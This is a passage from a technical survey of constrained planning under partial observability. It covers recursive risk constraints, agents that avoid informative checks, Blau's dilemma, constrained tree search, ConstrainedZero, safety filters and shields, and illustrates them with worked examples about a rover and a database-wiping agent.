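Approaching A and entering it after either report earns 12 at an expected cost of 5, so it beats taking B at the start. After a "rocky" report, the rover may incur a cost of 8 only if it would have incurred a cost of only 2 after the opposite report, which it did not receive. A planner therefore has to choose the actions for both reports together.

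This breaks optimal substructure, the property that an optimal plan consists of optimal plans for smaller problems that a planner can solve independently. Standard planning methods rely on this property when they work backwards from the last step. The recursion for expected cost in the previous section still holds for a fixed policy, but a planner can't use it to choose the best policy one belief at a time.

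Khonji and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic plan under such constraints is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to solve every case in polynomial time. This holds even with a horizon of two steps and a fully visible environment. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone has to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The items represent risky actions in different branches of the plan, and the weight limit represents the permitted risk. For a horizon of fixed length, they also give a polynomial-time algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as the user likes.

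Ho and colleagues call the rover's behaviour stochastic self-destruction. In half of all runs, the rover receives evidence of danger and then breaks its limit, even though it has an alternative that would not. They stress that the fault is in how the problem is stated, not in the algorithms, because an exact solution produces the same behaviour.

Replanning along the way does not fix this problem. The rover approaches tunnel A because it plans to enter whichever report it gets. If the report is "rocky" and the rover replans with a limit of 5, it switches to B and earns nothing. Its average reward is then 6, compared with 10 for taking B at the start.

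The database example has the same weakness. With a limit of 0.05 on expected cost, the best policy skips the check and wipes immediately with probability 3/8. Otherwise it checks and wipes only after "quiet". The figures are

reward = 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 6.4 = 7.75

expected harm = 3/8 × 0.1 + 5/8 × 0.02 = 0.05

The runs with a check stay 0.03 below the limit, and the agent uses that slack to exceed the limit by 0.05 in the other runs. So two customers of the same service could get different treatment because of a random draw. Khonji and colleagues remark that users rarely trust randomness in safety-critical decisions. Forbidding random choices would solve the problem here, since the best deterministic policy always checks and earns 6.4. It would change nothing in the cave, because the rover's policy is already deterministic.

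### The recursive constraint

The remedy that Ho and colleagues propose is to apply the limit again after every history the agent can reach. W(hₜ) adds up the expected costs of past actions, discounted to the start. The remaining allowance d(hₜ) is what the agent may still spend from this point, and it follows a simple recursion:

d(h₀) = ĉ

d(hₜ₊₁) = [ d(hₜ) − C(bₜ, aₜ) ] / γ

where C(bₜ, aₜ) is the expected cost of the action under the belief at the time. The policy must satisfy V_C(hₜ) ≤ d(hₜ) after every history. In the cave, approaching tunnel A costs nothing, so the rover still has its full allowance of 5 after a "rocky" report, and entering A would cost 8. The constraint forbids it. A low cost after "not rocky" can no longer make up for it.

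The remaining allowance is divided by γ at each step because the original limit gives later costs less weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, an unused allowance of 5 grows to almost 14 after 20 steps. A designer who thinks late harm matters as much as early harm should leave costs undiscounted and use a finite horizon.

W adds up the cost the agent expected from each action when it took it. Suppose the agent has several databases to clean up, with a limit of 0.05 for the whole job. It wipes the first after a "quiet" reading, which adds 0.027 to W. Customers' error messages then show that the database was in production, but W still includes only 0.027 for that wipe, so the agent has 0.023 left for the others. The constraint therefore limits the risks the agent takes but does not make it stop after an accident. An operator who wants the agent to stop has to add a separate rule.

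The recursive constraint restores optimal substructure once the planner treats the belief and the remaining allowance together as the state. Ho and colleagues also prove that if any policy satisfies the constraint, some deterministic policy is optimal. When a policy chooses randomly between two actions, the history records which one the agent took, and the constraint applies to that history. Each action must therefore be acceptable on its own, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the better one.

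In the database example with a limit of 0.05, the agent can no longer wipe without checking, as it did in 3/8 of runs under the expected-cost constraint, because each such wipe has an expected harm of 0.1. It now always checks first. It stops if the check returns "live", since a wipe would then have an expected harm of 0.31, and wipes if the check returns "quiet", since the expected harm is then only 0.027. On average it earns 6.4 with an expected harm of 0.02, compared with 7.75 and 0.05 under the expected-cost constraint.

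Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022) propose a less strict condition. They require a quantity that depends on the agent's future beliefs to stay within a limit with a chosen probability, so a bounded share of histories may break that limit.

### What the recursive constraint costs in practice

Ho and colleagues compared a planner for the recursive constraint with several planners for expected-cost constraints. Each problem limited the total discounted cost. In their version of the tiger problem, listening has a cost. In the rock-sampling problems, a rover looks for valuable rocks. In the tunnels problem, tunnels with larger rewards are more likely to contain damaging rocks. The table shows the average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the remaining allowance fell below zero.

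| Problem and cost limit | Expected-cost planner | Same planner, replanning at every step | Recursive planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave (5) | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger (3) | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, 4 rocks (1) | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, 7 rocks (1) | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, 8 rocks (1) | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
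| Tunnels (1) | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The results for the simplified cave match the calculation above, with about 6 for the rover that replans and 10 for the one that takes B from the start. In the tunnels problem, the expected-cost planner drove into the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even when it had observed rocks there.

The percentages overstate how badly the first planner did, because they measure compliance with a rule it had not been given. It largely met its own constraint, which was on average cost. The recursive constraint did not always reduce average harm. With four rocks, the two planners had average costs of 0.51 and 0.52, but the recursive one earned 38% less reward. In the tunnels problem, the recursive planner earned 36% less reward, but its average cost was 0.44, compared with 1.01 for the first planner. The recursive constraint reliably prevents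 a large expected cost in situations where the agent already has evidence of danger. Whether that justifies losing more than a third of the reward depends on who bears the harm in those situations.

The planner may also fail to terminate on some problems. On the largest problem, with 11 rocks, it found no plan better than driving straight to the exit within five minutes, and two of the expected-cost planners did no better.

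### When the agent does better not to look

In the database example, a recursive limit of 0.05 makes the agent check first, because it may not wipe otherwise. Suppose the operator raises the limit to 0.15. An unchecked wipe has an expected harm of 0.1, so the agent may now wipe immediately and earn a reward of 10. If it checks, it may still wipe after "quiet", but it has to stop after "live", because the expected harm of a wipe is then 0.31. Even with no penalty for checking, its expected reward would fall to 0.74 × 10 = 7.4. The agent therefore skips the check, although checking would cut the expected harm from 0.1 to 0.02.

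The effect of the check depends on where the limit lies. The last column compares the agent's reward when the check is free and unavoidable with its reward when there is no check.

| Recursive limit | Best policy | Reward | Expected harm | Effect of a free check on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.027 | Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 0.027 to 0.1 | Check, wipe after "quiet" | 6.4 | 0.02 | +7.4 |
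| 0.1 to about 0.31 | Wipe at once | 10 | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| Above about 0.31 | Wipe at once | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |

Between 0.1 and 0.31, the agent would give up as much as 2.6 of its reward to prevent an unwanted reading, and it declines the check if the check is optional. Its model is correct and it breaks no rule. It avoids the reading because a result of "live" would rule out an action that it is allowed to take without knowing.

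This can happen with any informative check, because the possible beliefs after it average out to the belief before it. Here, 0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.027 is about 0.1, the same as before the check. If one reading would lower the estimated risk, another must raise it, and if the risk is already just below the limit, the constraint will forbid the action after the higher reading.

The same thing happens in the cave problem that motivated the recursive constraint. If the rover's sensor were off, entering tunnel A would have an expected cost of 5, so the constraint would permit it and the rover would earn 12. With the sensor on, the best the rover can do is take tunnel B and earn 10. The expected cost is 5 in both cases, so the sensor lowers the rover's reward by 2 without reducing the damage.

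Ordinary decision theory rules this out. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) recalls Blackwell's result that adding noise to a signal just before a decision never raises the best expected utility a rational decision-maker can get. A decision-maker with the clearer signal could always add the noise or ignore the signal. The same argument applies to an expected-cost constraint computed once from the starting belief. With a limit of 0.15, the agent can ignore a free reading and wipe anyway, for the same reward and expected cost as before. Under the recursive constraint, it cannot ignore the reading, because the reading changes the belief that determines which actions it may take.

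### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers met this problem fifty years ago in chance-constrained programming, which optimises a plan while limiting the probability that it breaks its requirements. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which information has negative value. The expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is what a decision-maker gains from an imperfect test, is below zero. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the gain from learning the truth, is even lower.

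The database example reproduces this inequality if a limit of 0.15 applies to the probability of harm at the time of the wipe. Without any information, the agent wipes and earns 10. Suppose a free test flags half of all production systems and never flags a copy. A flag then has probability 0.05, and the agent stops when it sees one, so it earns 9.5 on average. With a perfect test, which flags every production system, the average falls to 9. The first test is therefore worth −0.5 and the perfect test −1. These values count only reward and leave out the expected harm, which falls from 0.1 to 0.05 with the first test and to 0 with the perfect one.

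Charnes and Cooper, who had helped to invent chance-constrained programming, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They separated the two parts of the dilemma, the wrong order and the negative signs, and complained that Blau had only sketched the philosophical objections he drew from them. Hogan, Morris and Thompson then criticised the method itself in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the decision-maker can correct a shortfall later by incurring a penalty. They judged chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people who applied it took the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper answered in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained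 Programming”* (1983) that their critics had condemned the method based on a single artificial example and had analysed that example wrongly.

Jagannathan (1985) instead attached a utility function to the chance-constrained problem, which turned it into one of maximising expected utility, and showed that the expected value of information is then never negative. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that the new problem is not equivalent to the old one, so this result does not refute Blau. Jagannathan, in *Response* (1987), claimed to show by a counterexample that LaValle's argument rested on a misstated result. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it remains to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

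LaValle's objection matters for agent design because replacing a limit with a utility function changes the problem the operator set, even though the agent may well then value information properly. The operator may have chosen a limit because nobody could agree on how much weight to give harm.

### What a designer can do about it

One answer is to accept the result. When the agent in the example learns more, the limit protects customers better, and that added protection lowers the agent's reward. This explains the negative sign, but it doesn't help the customers if the agent can decline the check.

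Going back to a limit computed once from the starting belief removes the incentive to avoid information. But with a limit of 0.15 on expected cost, the agent still wipes without checking, because it has no reason to check. At tighter limits, the self-destructive behaviour returns.

A tighter recursive limit works in the example, where any value between about 0.027 and 0.1 makes the agent check. But no single limit works for every starting belief. If the probability of production is 0.04 and the limit is 0.05, the agent may wipe without checking. A "live" reading would raise the probability to 0.14 and rule out the wipe, so the agent would again prefer not to check.

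The designer can also keep the recursive limit and subtract a penalty for expected harm from the reward. With a limit of 0.15 and a penalty above 45 for a destroyed production system, the agent in the example chooses to check. Choosing the penalty is again difficult, but a bad choice has smaller consequences because the limit still applies if the penalty is too low.

A more direct rule lets the agent skip an available check only if the action would stay within the limit whatever the check showed. In the example, an unchecked wipe fails this test because a "live" reading would put its expected cost at 0.31, above the limit. The agent therefore gains nothing by staying ignorant, so it checks first and earns 6.4. The designer has to specify which checks count as available and how much effort they justify, because otherwise the agent could always find one more thing to check.

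The problem does not arise under the almost-sure and worst-case requirements. An observation can only rule out states the agent considered possible, so an action that was safe in all of them is still safe in the rest. An agent under either requirement never has a reason to avoid evidence. In the database example, it also never wipes anything unless it has a check that can completely rule out production.

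## Planning during operation under a risk limit

Comparing every conditional plan takes too long on larger problems, so most agents plan as they act. At each step they look ahead from the current belief, carry out one action, update the belief with what they observe, and plan again. They often look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and averages the results. An agent that relies on this search can stay within a risk limit only if the danger appears in its simulations.

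### How tree search works on beliefs

The search needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation, a reward and a cost. It builds a tree in which each node is a history that could follow from the present. One simulation runs as follows:

1. Draw a hidden state from the current belief.
2. Choose the action with the highest score, Q(h, a) + κ √(log N(h) / N(h, a)). Q is the average reward so far after taking action a at history h, and N counts visits. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
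3. Run the simulator and move to the node for that action and the simulated observation.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. Add it, and estimate the remaining reward by following a simple default policy or by using a trained network.
5. Pass the total reward R back along the path, updating each average by Q ← Q + (R − Q)/N.

In the database example, suppose 1,000 simulations begin with a check. About 100 of them start in production and 900 in a copy. Around 740 return "quiet", and about 20 of those started in production, a share of 0.027, which matches Bayes' rule. The search doesn't need to calculate this belief explicitly, because grouping the simulations by observation leaves the sampled states in the right proportions.

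But if only 50 simulations wipe the database after "quiet", there is a 25% chance that none of them started in production. The search would then estimate the risk of wiping as zero. Nodes deeper in the tree get fewer simulations, so their estimates of rare harm are even less reliable.

Some planners store a whole belief at each node and update it after every simulated observation. This takes more computation, but it lets them calculate an action's immediate risk from the full belief instead of a few sampled states. If observations are continuous, two simulations almost never produce the same observation, so the tree would grow wide without getting deeper. Planners therefore limit the number of branches at a node and raise the limit slowly as the node gets more visits. All these methods assume the simulator's observation model is correct.

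### A price on cost that the search adjusts

To add an expected-cost constraint, a planner can put a price λ on cost and solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of V_R(π) − λ (V_C(π) − ĉ)

where V_R and V_C are the expected total reward and cost of policy π, and ĉ is the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough λ makes its score as low as one likes, so the best policy has to respect the limit.

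Cost-constrained partially observable Monte Carlo planning (CC-POMCP), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, adjusts λ, the weight on cost, during the search. It tracks an average reward Q_R and an average cost Q_C for each action, and scores actions by Q_R − λQ_C plus the exploration term. After each simulation it adds α(Q_C − ĉ) to λ, where α is a step size, Q_C is the estimated cost of the current best action, and ĉ is the cost limit. λ therefore rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

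With a limit of 0.05 in the database example, the penalty would settle near 45, where wiping at once and checking first score the same. Below 45, the search selects wiping at once, which exceeds the limit, so the penalty rises. Above 45, it selects checking first, which stays within the limit, so the penalty falls. The designer doesn't have to find the penalty by hand, but the agent still has to choose between the two plans at random.

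CC-POMCP can also miss the best plan because it uses the same penalty weight for risk at every node. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the best plan starts with one action and then switches to another. A high weight leads the search to a cautious plan with little reward, a low weight leads it to a plan that breaks the limit, and no single weight leads it to the best plan.

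Stocco and colleagues give each history its own penalty weight. Their method starts each new node with its parent's weight, then adjusts the weight to the budget that remains at that point, (ĉ − c̄)/γ, where c̄ is the estimated cost of the last action. The remaining allowance in the recursive constraint is calculated the same way, and they suggest that their method could be used for such constraints.

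The two versions were compared on three problems. The first was the tiger problem with a separate cost. In the second, LightDark, a robot must find out where it is by moving to a well-lit area before it heads for the goal. In the third, an agent injects carbon dioxide underground and must avoid leaks.

| Problem and cost limit | One price: reward, cost, runs over the limit | Price for each history: reward, cost, runs over the limit |
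|---|---|---|
| Tiger (0.9) | −4.83, 0.66, 59% | −16.17, 0.30, 27% |
| LightDark (0.1) | 30.31, 0.092, 10% | 28.00, 0.017, 2% |
| Carbon storage (0) | 3.90, 0.001, 80% | 3.93, 0.001, 90% |

In the tiger problem, the single penalty weight settled so low that the agent opened a door immediately. With separate penalty weights, the agent listened first, which was safer but earned much less reward. Both versions met the limit on average, though many individual runs exceeded it. The carbon-storage figures come from only ten runs, so the difference between 80% and 90% is a single run.

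Neither version guarantees safety if the search stops early, because the penalty weights may not have settled. Separate weights can also take longer to settle, because each is updated only from simulations that pass through its own node. A rarely visited node therefore has a poor cost estimate and a weight still close to its parent's.

### ConstrainedZero

A trained network can supply the estimates that a short search lacks. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) combines tree search over beliefs with a network that predicts failure. The agent maximises reward under a chance constraint, so the designer sets a target failure probability Δ₀ instead of a penalty.

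The network takes a summary of the belief, its mean and standard deviation, and returns three estimates:

- how promising each action is, which tells the search what to try first;
- the value of the belief;
- the probability that the agent will fail at some point from there on.

Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent runs many simulated episodes, choosing actions by tree search with the current network. For every step, it records the belief, the weight the search gave each action, the reward that followed, and whether the episode failed at that step or later. In the second, the network trains on these records.

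The summary may leave out information that matters for safety. Suppose there is a pit at position 0. A robot that is at −1 or 1 with equal probability is certainly not in the pit. A robot that is at 0 with probability 3/4, and at −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each, is probably in the pit. Both beliefs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the network has to give them the same estimate. The search calculates the immediate risk of an action from the full belief, so the error affects only the predicted future risk.

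For each simulated action, the search combines the immediate failure probability p with the later one p′ in the same form as execution risk, with a discount δ on future failures:

p + δ(1 − p)p′

The search averages the result over simulations to get F(b, a), the estimated failure probability of action a in belief b. With δ = 1, the formula is correct if immediate and later failures are independent, as Moss and colleagues assume. If both depend on the same hidden state, the formula can underestimate or overestimate the risk. For example, if exactly one of two servers is live and the agent wipes both without learning anything in between, it is certain to destroy the live one, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If two databases are either both production, with probability 0.1, or both copies, wiping them has a failure probability of 0.1, but the formula gives 0.19.

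The agent then considers only actions whose F(b, a) is below a threshold, both inside the search and when it picks its real action. If the threshold were fixed at Δ₀, there might be no such action. ConstrainedZero therefore keeps a separate threshold Δ(b) for each belief in the tree, starting at Δ₀, and changes it whenever a failure estimate changes:

- if F(b, a) > Δ(b), the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀);
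- otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀.

The step size η controls how fast this happens. The algorithm keeps Δ(b) between the lowest and highest failure estimates of the actions it has tried in that belief, so at least one action always passes. It then filters actions using the larger of Δ(b) and Δ₀, so the threshold can be looser than the target but never stricter.

Suppose the target is 0.01, η is 0.1, and the three available actions have failure estimates of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.3. One estimate above the threshold raises the threshold to 0.109, which allows the first two actions. Each estimate below the threshold then lowers it by 0.001, so excluding the second action takes about 30 more updates. These accumulate quickly at the root of the tree, where every simulation adds one. The threshold may stay high at a belief that the search rarely visits.

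Moss and colleagues tested the method in 100 runs on each of three problems. In their version of LightDark, the agent fails if it stops outside the goal. In the aircraft problem, it fails if it ends an encounter within 50 metres of another aircraft's altitude, and it loses reward for unnecessary alerts and changes of direction. In carbon storage, any leak is a failure. The table gives the failure rate and then the average reward.

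| Version | LightDark (target 1%) | Aircraft (target 1%) | Carbon storage (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1%, 1.86 | 32%, 0.00 | 100%, 6.87 |
| Network's preferred action, no search | 1%, 12.88 | 0%, −0.86 | 6%, 2.45 |
| Lowest predicted failure, one step ahead | 80%, 0.05 | 0%, −1.62 | 0%, 0.00 |

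Surprisingly, the fixed threshold was much less safe than the adaptive one, which can loosen. This may be because the code multiplies an action's score by zero if the action fails the filter. When every action fails, they all score zero, and the search no longer ranks the less risky ones higher. An adaptive threshold prevents this because it always admits at least one action.

On LightDark, ConstrainedZero earned more reward for its level of safety than the same kind of planner with a penalty for failure and no constraint. This held for every penalty tested, from 10 to 1,000.

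The results match the targets, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a 1% failure rate. An agent with a true rate of 3% would fail at most once in 100 runs about one time in five. Moss and colleagues cite a convergence result for the method behind the adaptive threshold, but acknowledge that approximate estimates may cause deviations from the target. The update rule balances when 1% of the failure estimates are above the threshold, which is different from a 1% chance of failure.

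If the network underestimates the risk at a belief that training rarely reached, the filter can allow a dangerous action. More search corrects the estimate only if some simulations reach the failure, and the network may direct the search away from the actions that would reveal it.

### Separate controllers for safety and information

ConstrainedZero handles reward, information and safety in one search. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, from March 2026, argues that this forces robots into a poor compromise, because a search with short time steps doesn't look far enough ahead to plan how to gather information, and one with long steps reacts to danger too late.

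The paper studies reach-avoid problems, in which a robot has to reach a goal and stay out of unsafe areas, each with a chosen probability. The method represents the belief by thousands of sampled states, called particles, and uses three controllers. One steers the average particle towards the goal. Another makes the smallest change to that command that is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty about its position. This second controller uses a control Lyapunov function, a learned function of the belief whose value has to keep decreasing until the robot knows where it is.

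The last controller is a safety filter based on a control barrier function, which limits how fast a state may approach danger depending on how close it already is. The filter records the closest each particle has come to the unsafe area since the last measurement and ranks the particles by this distance. It then finds the smallest change to the command that keeps the safest particles out of that area. With 8,000 particles and a permitted risk of 1%, it protects 7,921 and may ignore the 79 ranked least safe. If the true state is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, it has at least a 99% chance of being among those protected.

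The guarantee covers the time between two measurements, and it needs the following assumptions:

- the particles are independent samples from the true belief;
- the barrier function would keep the robot safe if it could see its state;
- there is always a command that protects all the chosen particles.

If the permitted risk is δ in each of M intervals, the probability of staying safe throughout is at least (1 − δ)ᴹ. The experiments take 50 measurements in ten seconds, so a 1% risk per interval guarantees only a 61% chance of staying safe for that long. Guaranteeing 99% would require a permitted risk of about 0.02% per interval, and the ranking argument would then need about 5,000 particles.

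The longer guarantee also assumes that a measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. This is a strong assumption, although no violation was observed in the experiments. If the estimated risk is already at the limit, an unfavourable reading raises it above the limit, as "live" does in the database example.

The simulations used a LightDark variant in which the best measurements are at the edge of the unsafe area, and a two-dimensional task in which the robot measures its distance to an antenna. Each had 100 runs. The table gives the shares of runs that reached the goal, that stayed safe, and that did both.

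| Method | LightDark: reached, safe, both | Antenna: reached, safe, both |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search (CPOMCPOW), time step 1 | 72%, 69%, 40% | not reported |
| Tree search (CPOMCPOW), time step 0.1 | 52%, 86%, 47% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Goal controller only | 51%, 100%, 51% | 53%, 37%, 33% |
| Goal controller and safety filter | 51%, 100%, 51% | 5%, 98%, 5% |
| Goal and information controllers | 100%, 3%, 3% | 97%, 41%, 40% |
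| All three controllers | 99%, 100%, 99% | 95%, 98%, 95% |

Another tree search did slightly better on LightDark, with 56% of runs both safe and successful. However, the comparison favours the new design because the tree searches were solving a different problem. They limited expected cost rather than the probability of failure, and received distances to the goal and the unsafe area as reward and cost. The comparison did not include ConstrainedZero, which does limit the probability of failure.

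In a further task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, and it would not move unless it was allowed a 10% risk per interval. Over 50 intervals, the guaranteed chance of staying safe falls below 1%, although the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. The safety filter can also conflict with the goal controller. In one case it blocked every move the controller proposed, and the robot stood still until time ran out. Having the robot move in the most informative direction after a second without progress solved the problem, but this fix comes with no guarantee. The system also ran on a floating platform that imitates weightlessness, where it used 8,000 particles and updated the safety filter 50 times a second.

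The filter computes the risk directly from the particles, without using a learned failure estimate. If the information controller is bad, it is more likely to leave the robot lost than to send it into danger. But the particles can miss an unlikely state. If the robot's true position has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 45% chance that none of the 8,000 initial particles represents it, and later measurements can only change the weights of existing particles.

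### Estimating the hazard of each action without a belief

In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, May 2026), the agent predicts the risk ρ̂ that each possible action will soon lead to a safety violation. It bases these predictions on a short window of recent observations and actions instead of an explicit belief.

The agent also has several networks that estimate the value of each action. It combines the highest estimate, Q⁺, and the lowest, Q⁻:

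Q_gate = (1 − ρ̂) Q⁺ + ρ̂ Q⁻

If the estimates range from 2 to 10, an action with a risk of 0.05 gets a value of 9.6 and one with a risk of 0.2 gets 8.4. The agent picks the action with the highest combined value among those whose risk is at most 0.25, or the least risky action if none qualifies. Mixing the estimates changes an action's value only when the networks disagree. If they all give a dangerous action the same high value, the agent relies on the risk threshold and on a penalty applied to predicted risk during training to avoid it.

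The first test was insulin dosing in a diabetes simulator, with ten virtual patients in each age group over 14 days. The agent sees glucose readings but not meals or how much insulin has yet to take effect. It chooses a dose every three minutes using a 24-minute window. PID is a classical feedback controller, and PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Method | Adults: time in range, time too low | Adolescents: time in range, time too low |
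|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0%, 4.2% | 71.6%, 11.2% |
| Belief-based planner | 74.4%, 11.6% | 56.9%, 10.0% |
| PID | 80.4%, 9.7% | 66.6%, 20.3% |
| PPO | 77.3%, 2.2% | 65.7%, 13.8% |
| PPO with safety measures | 76.0%, 1.9% | 66.3%, 13.3% |

Risk gating kept glucose in range the longest and took 4.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for the belief-based planner. In both groups, however, patients spent less time at dangerously low glucose under at least one other method. Results also varied so much between patients that risk gating's small lead over PID among adults is weak evidence that it works better. Rules that withheld insulin when glucose was low or falling also protected the patients, so the results can't be attributed to the learned risk estimate alone.

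The other tests were two navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot problems. Here risk gating had the best ratio of reward to cost of all the methods. On the goal-reaching task, it earned 5.4 at a cost of 36.9, compared with 11.4 at a cost of 109.9 for PPO and −0.7 at a cost of 101.5 for the belief-based planner. On the circling task, risk gating's cost was 106.5. The paper scales costs so that 25 counts as 1. Risk gating exceeded that level on both tasks, so a good ratio doesn't show that an agent respects a limit.

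In theory, if the predicted risk is within ε of the true risk for every history and action, and some action always has a predicted risk below the threshold τ, the chosen action is guaranteed to have a true risk of at most τ + ε. Liu and colleagues suggest basing ε on Hoeffding's inequality, under which the frequency of an event in n independent samples is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, this gives an ε of 0.014. But if a history occurs only 20 times in the data, those samples alone give an ε of 0.30, which is larger than the threshold of 0.25. A network can also use evidence from similar histories, but the inequality doesn't show that those histories are equally dangerous.

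In the glucose tests, the predicted risk and the risk calculated afterwards from the actual glucose level were on the same side of the threshold 98% of the time. That figure is an average over ordinary operation, so errors in rare histories hardly affect it. The method also predicts risk only a short way ahead. Deleting a backup could be classed as safe because the harm comes later, when somebody needs to restore the data.

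### Training with the hidden state visible

An agent that cannot see the hidden state during operation may still have access to it when training in a simulator, where the true state is available. *PIGDreamer* (2025) uses this privileged information while learning a model of the environment and training a policy inside it. During training, the networks that estimate future reward and cost can use the hidden state, but the policy acts only on what it will be able to observe during operation.

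In the database example, a cost estimator with access to the hidden state only has to learn that wiping costs 1 in production and 0 in a copy. Without that access, it has to learn that wiping after "quiet" costs 0.027 on average, from data in which 36 of 37 wipes do no harm. Privileged information can make rare harms easier to learn, but it does not limit the risk of the finished policy, and it cannot help with a hidden state that the simulator never produces.

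## Shields that remove unsafe actions

The planners in the previous section estimate how risky each action is, so they can allow a dangerous action if they underestimate its risk. A shield is a separate component that uses a model of the environment to find the actions that could lead to harm and removes them from the agent's choices. The agent can then use any method to choose among the remaining actions. Most of the shields described here enforce an almost-sure requirement, which means the probability of ever entering a failure state must be zero.

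### Why only the belief support matters

If no risk is acceptable, a dangerous state with a probability of 1% rules out an action just as firmly as one with a probability of 50%. The shield can therefore ignore the probabilities and track only the belief support B, the set of states the agent could be in. After action a and observation o, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }

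In words, B′ contains every state that the action could have led to and that could have produced the observation.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) defines a support as winning if some policy that starts there reaches a goal with probability one and never enters a failure state. The winning region is the set of winning supports. The shield permits an action in a support B only if every support that could follow, whatever the agent observes, is in the winning region. The definition includes a goal because an agent could otherwise stay safe by getting stuck.

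### An example with five cells

A robot starts in a cell with a lookout to the west and a ledge to the east. From the ledge it can step north or south. One of those cells contains a pit and the other is the goal, but the robot doesn't know which. It can see the pit from the lookout. It can wait anywhere and move freely between the start and the lookout, but it cannot climb back up from the ledge.

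The robot always knows its own cell, so a support consists of that cell and the possible places for the pit. The winning region follows by elimination:

1. Begin with every support in which the robot is not in the pit.
2. Remove the support in which the robot is on the ledge and the pit could be in either cell. A step north or south might end in the pit, and a robot that waits never reaches the goal.
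3. At the start, with the pit's place unknown, a move east would now leave the region, so forbid it. A move west leads to the lookout, where the robot finds out where the pit is. This support stays.
4. In all the other supports the robot knows where the pit is and has a safe route, so nothing more drops out.

The table gives the permitted actions.

| Robot's cell | Pit is north | Pit is south | Pit could be in either cell |
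|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout | Wait, east | Wait, east | Cannot occur |
| Start | Wait, west, east | Wait, west, east | Wait, west |
| Ledge | Wait, south | Wait, north | Not winning |

The shield blocks the uninformed move to the ledge even though the ledge itself is harmless. It would still block the move if the pit had only a one-in-a-million chance of being in the north cell.

A robot can obey the shield and still wait forever without reaching its goal. Junges and colleagues' guarantee that the agent reaches the goal holds only if the agent is fair, meaning that it keeps trying every permitted action in any support it keeps returning to. An agent that explores at random is fair.

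### Why the same approach fails for a risk limit

*Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves that every almost surely winning policy takes only actions in the permitted set. A shield based on the whole winning region therefore never removes an action that such a policy would take.

When the safety requirement tolerates some risk, a shield can no longer, in general, guarantee safety without interfering with acceptable policies, even when the agent sees the state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves this with a small example. An agent ends up in one of two situations with equal probability, and each offers a safe action and a disastrous one. The limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one situation meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both makes disaster certain.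 The shield has information only about the situation that occurs, so it can't distinguish these policies. If it allows the disastrous action in both situations, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with an acceptable policy. It can still enforce the limit by allowing the disastrous action in only one situation, chosen in advance.

### Too many supports to list

A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, one for each non-empty subset of the states. Observations rule some of these out, because all the states in a support must fit the latest observation, but they may not rule out many. In one of Junges and colleagues' problems, a robot in a 6 × 6 maze observes only whether it is in a trap or at the exit. The model has 37 states and about 1.1 billion supports, roughly the number of subsets that can be formed from 30 cells that look the same to the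 robot. The 8 × 8 version has 65 states and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports.

Their algorithm uses a solver for logical constraints to build the winning region without listing every support. It finds a simple policy that is safe from some supports, adds those supports to the region, and lets later policies finish by switching to an earlier one. Every subset of a winning support is also winning, so the algorithm stores only the largest winning supports. It took 2 seconds on the smaller maze and 30 seconds on the larger one, where only about one support in 760 was winning. The algorithm can miss winning supports, which makes the shield stricter but not less safe.

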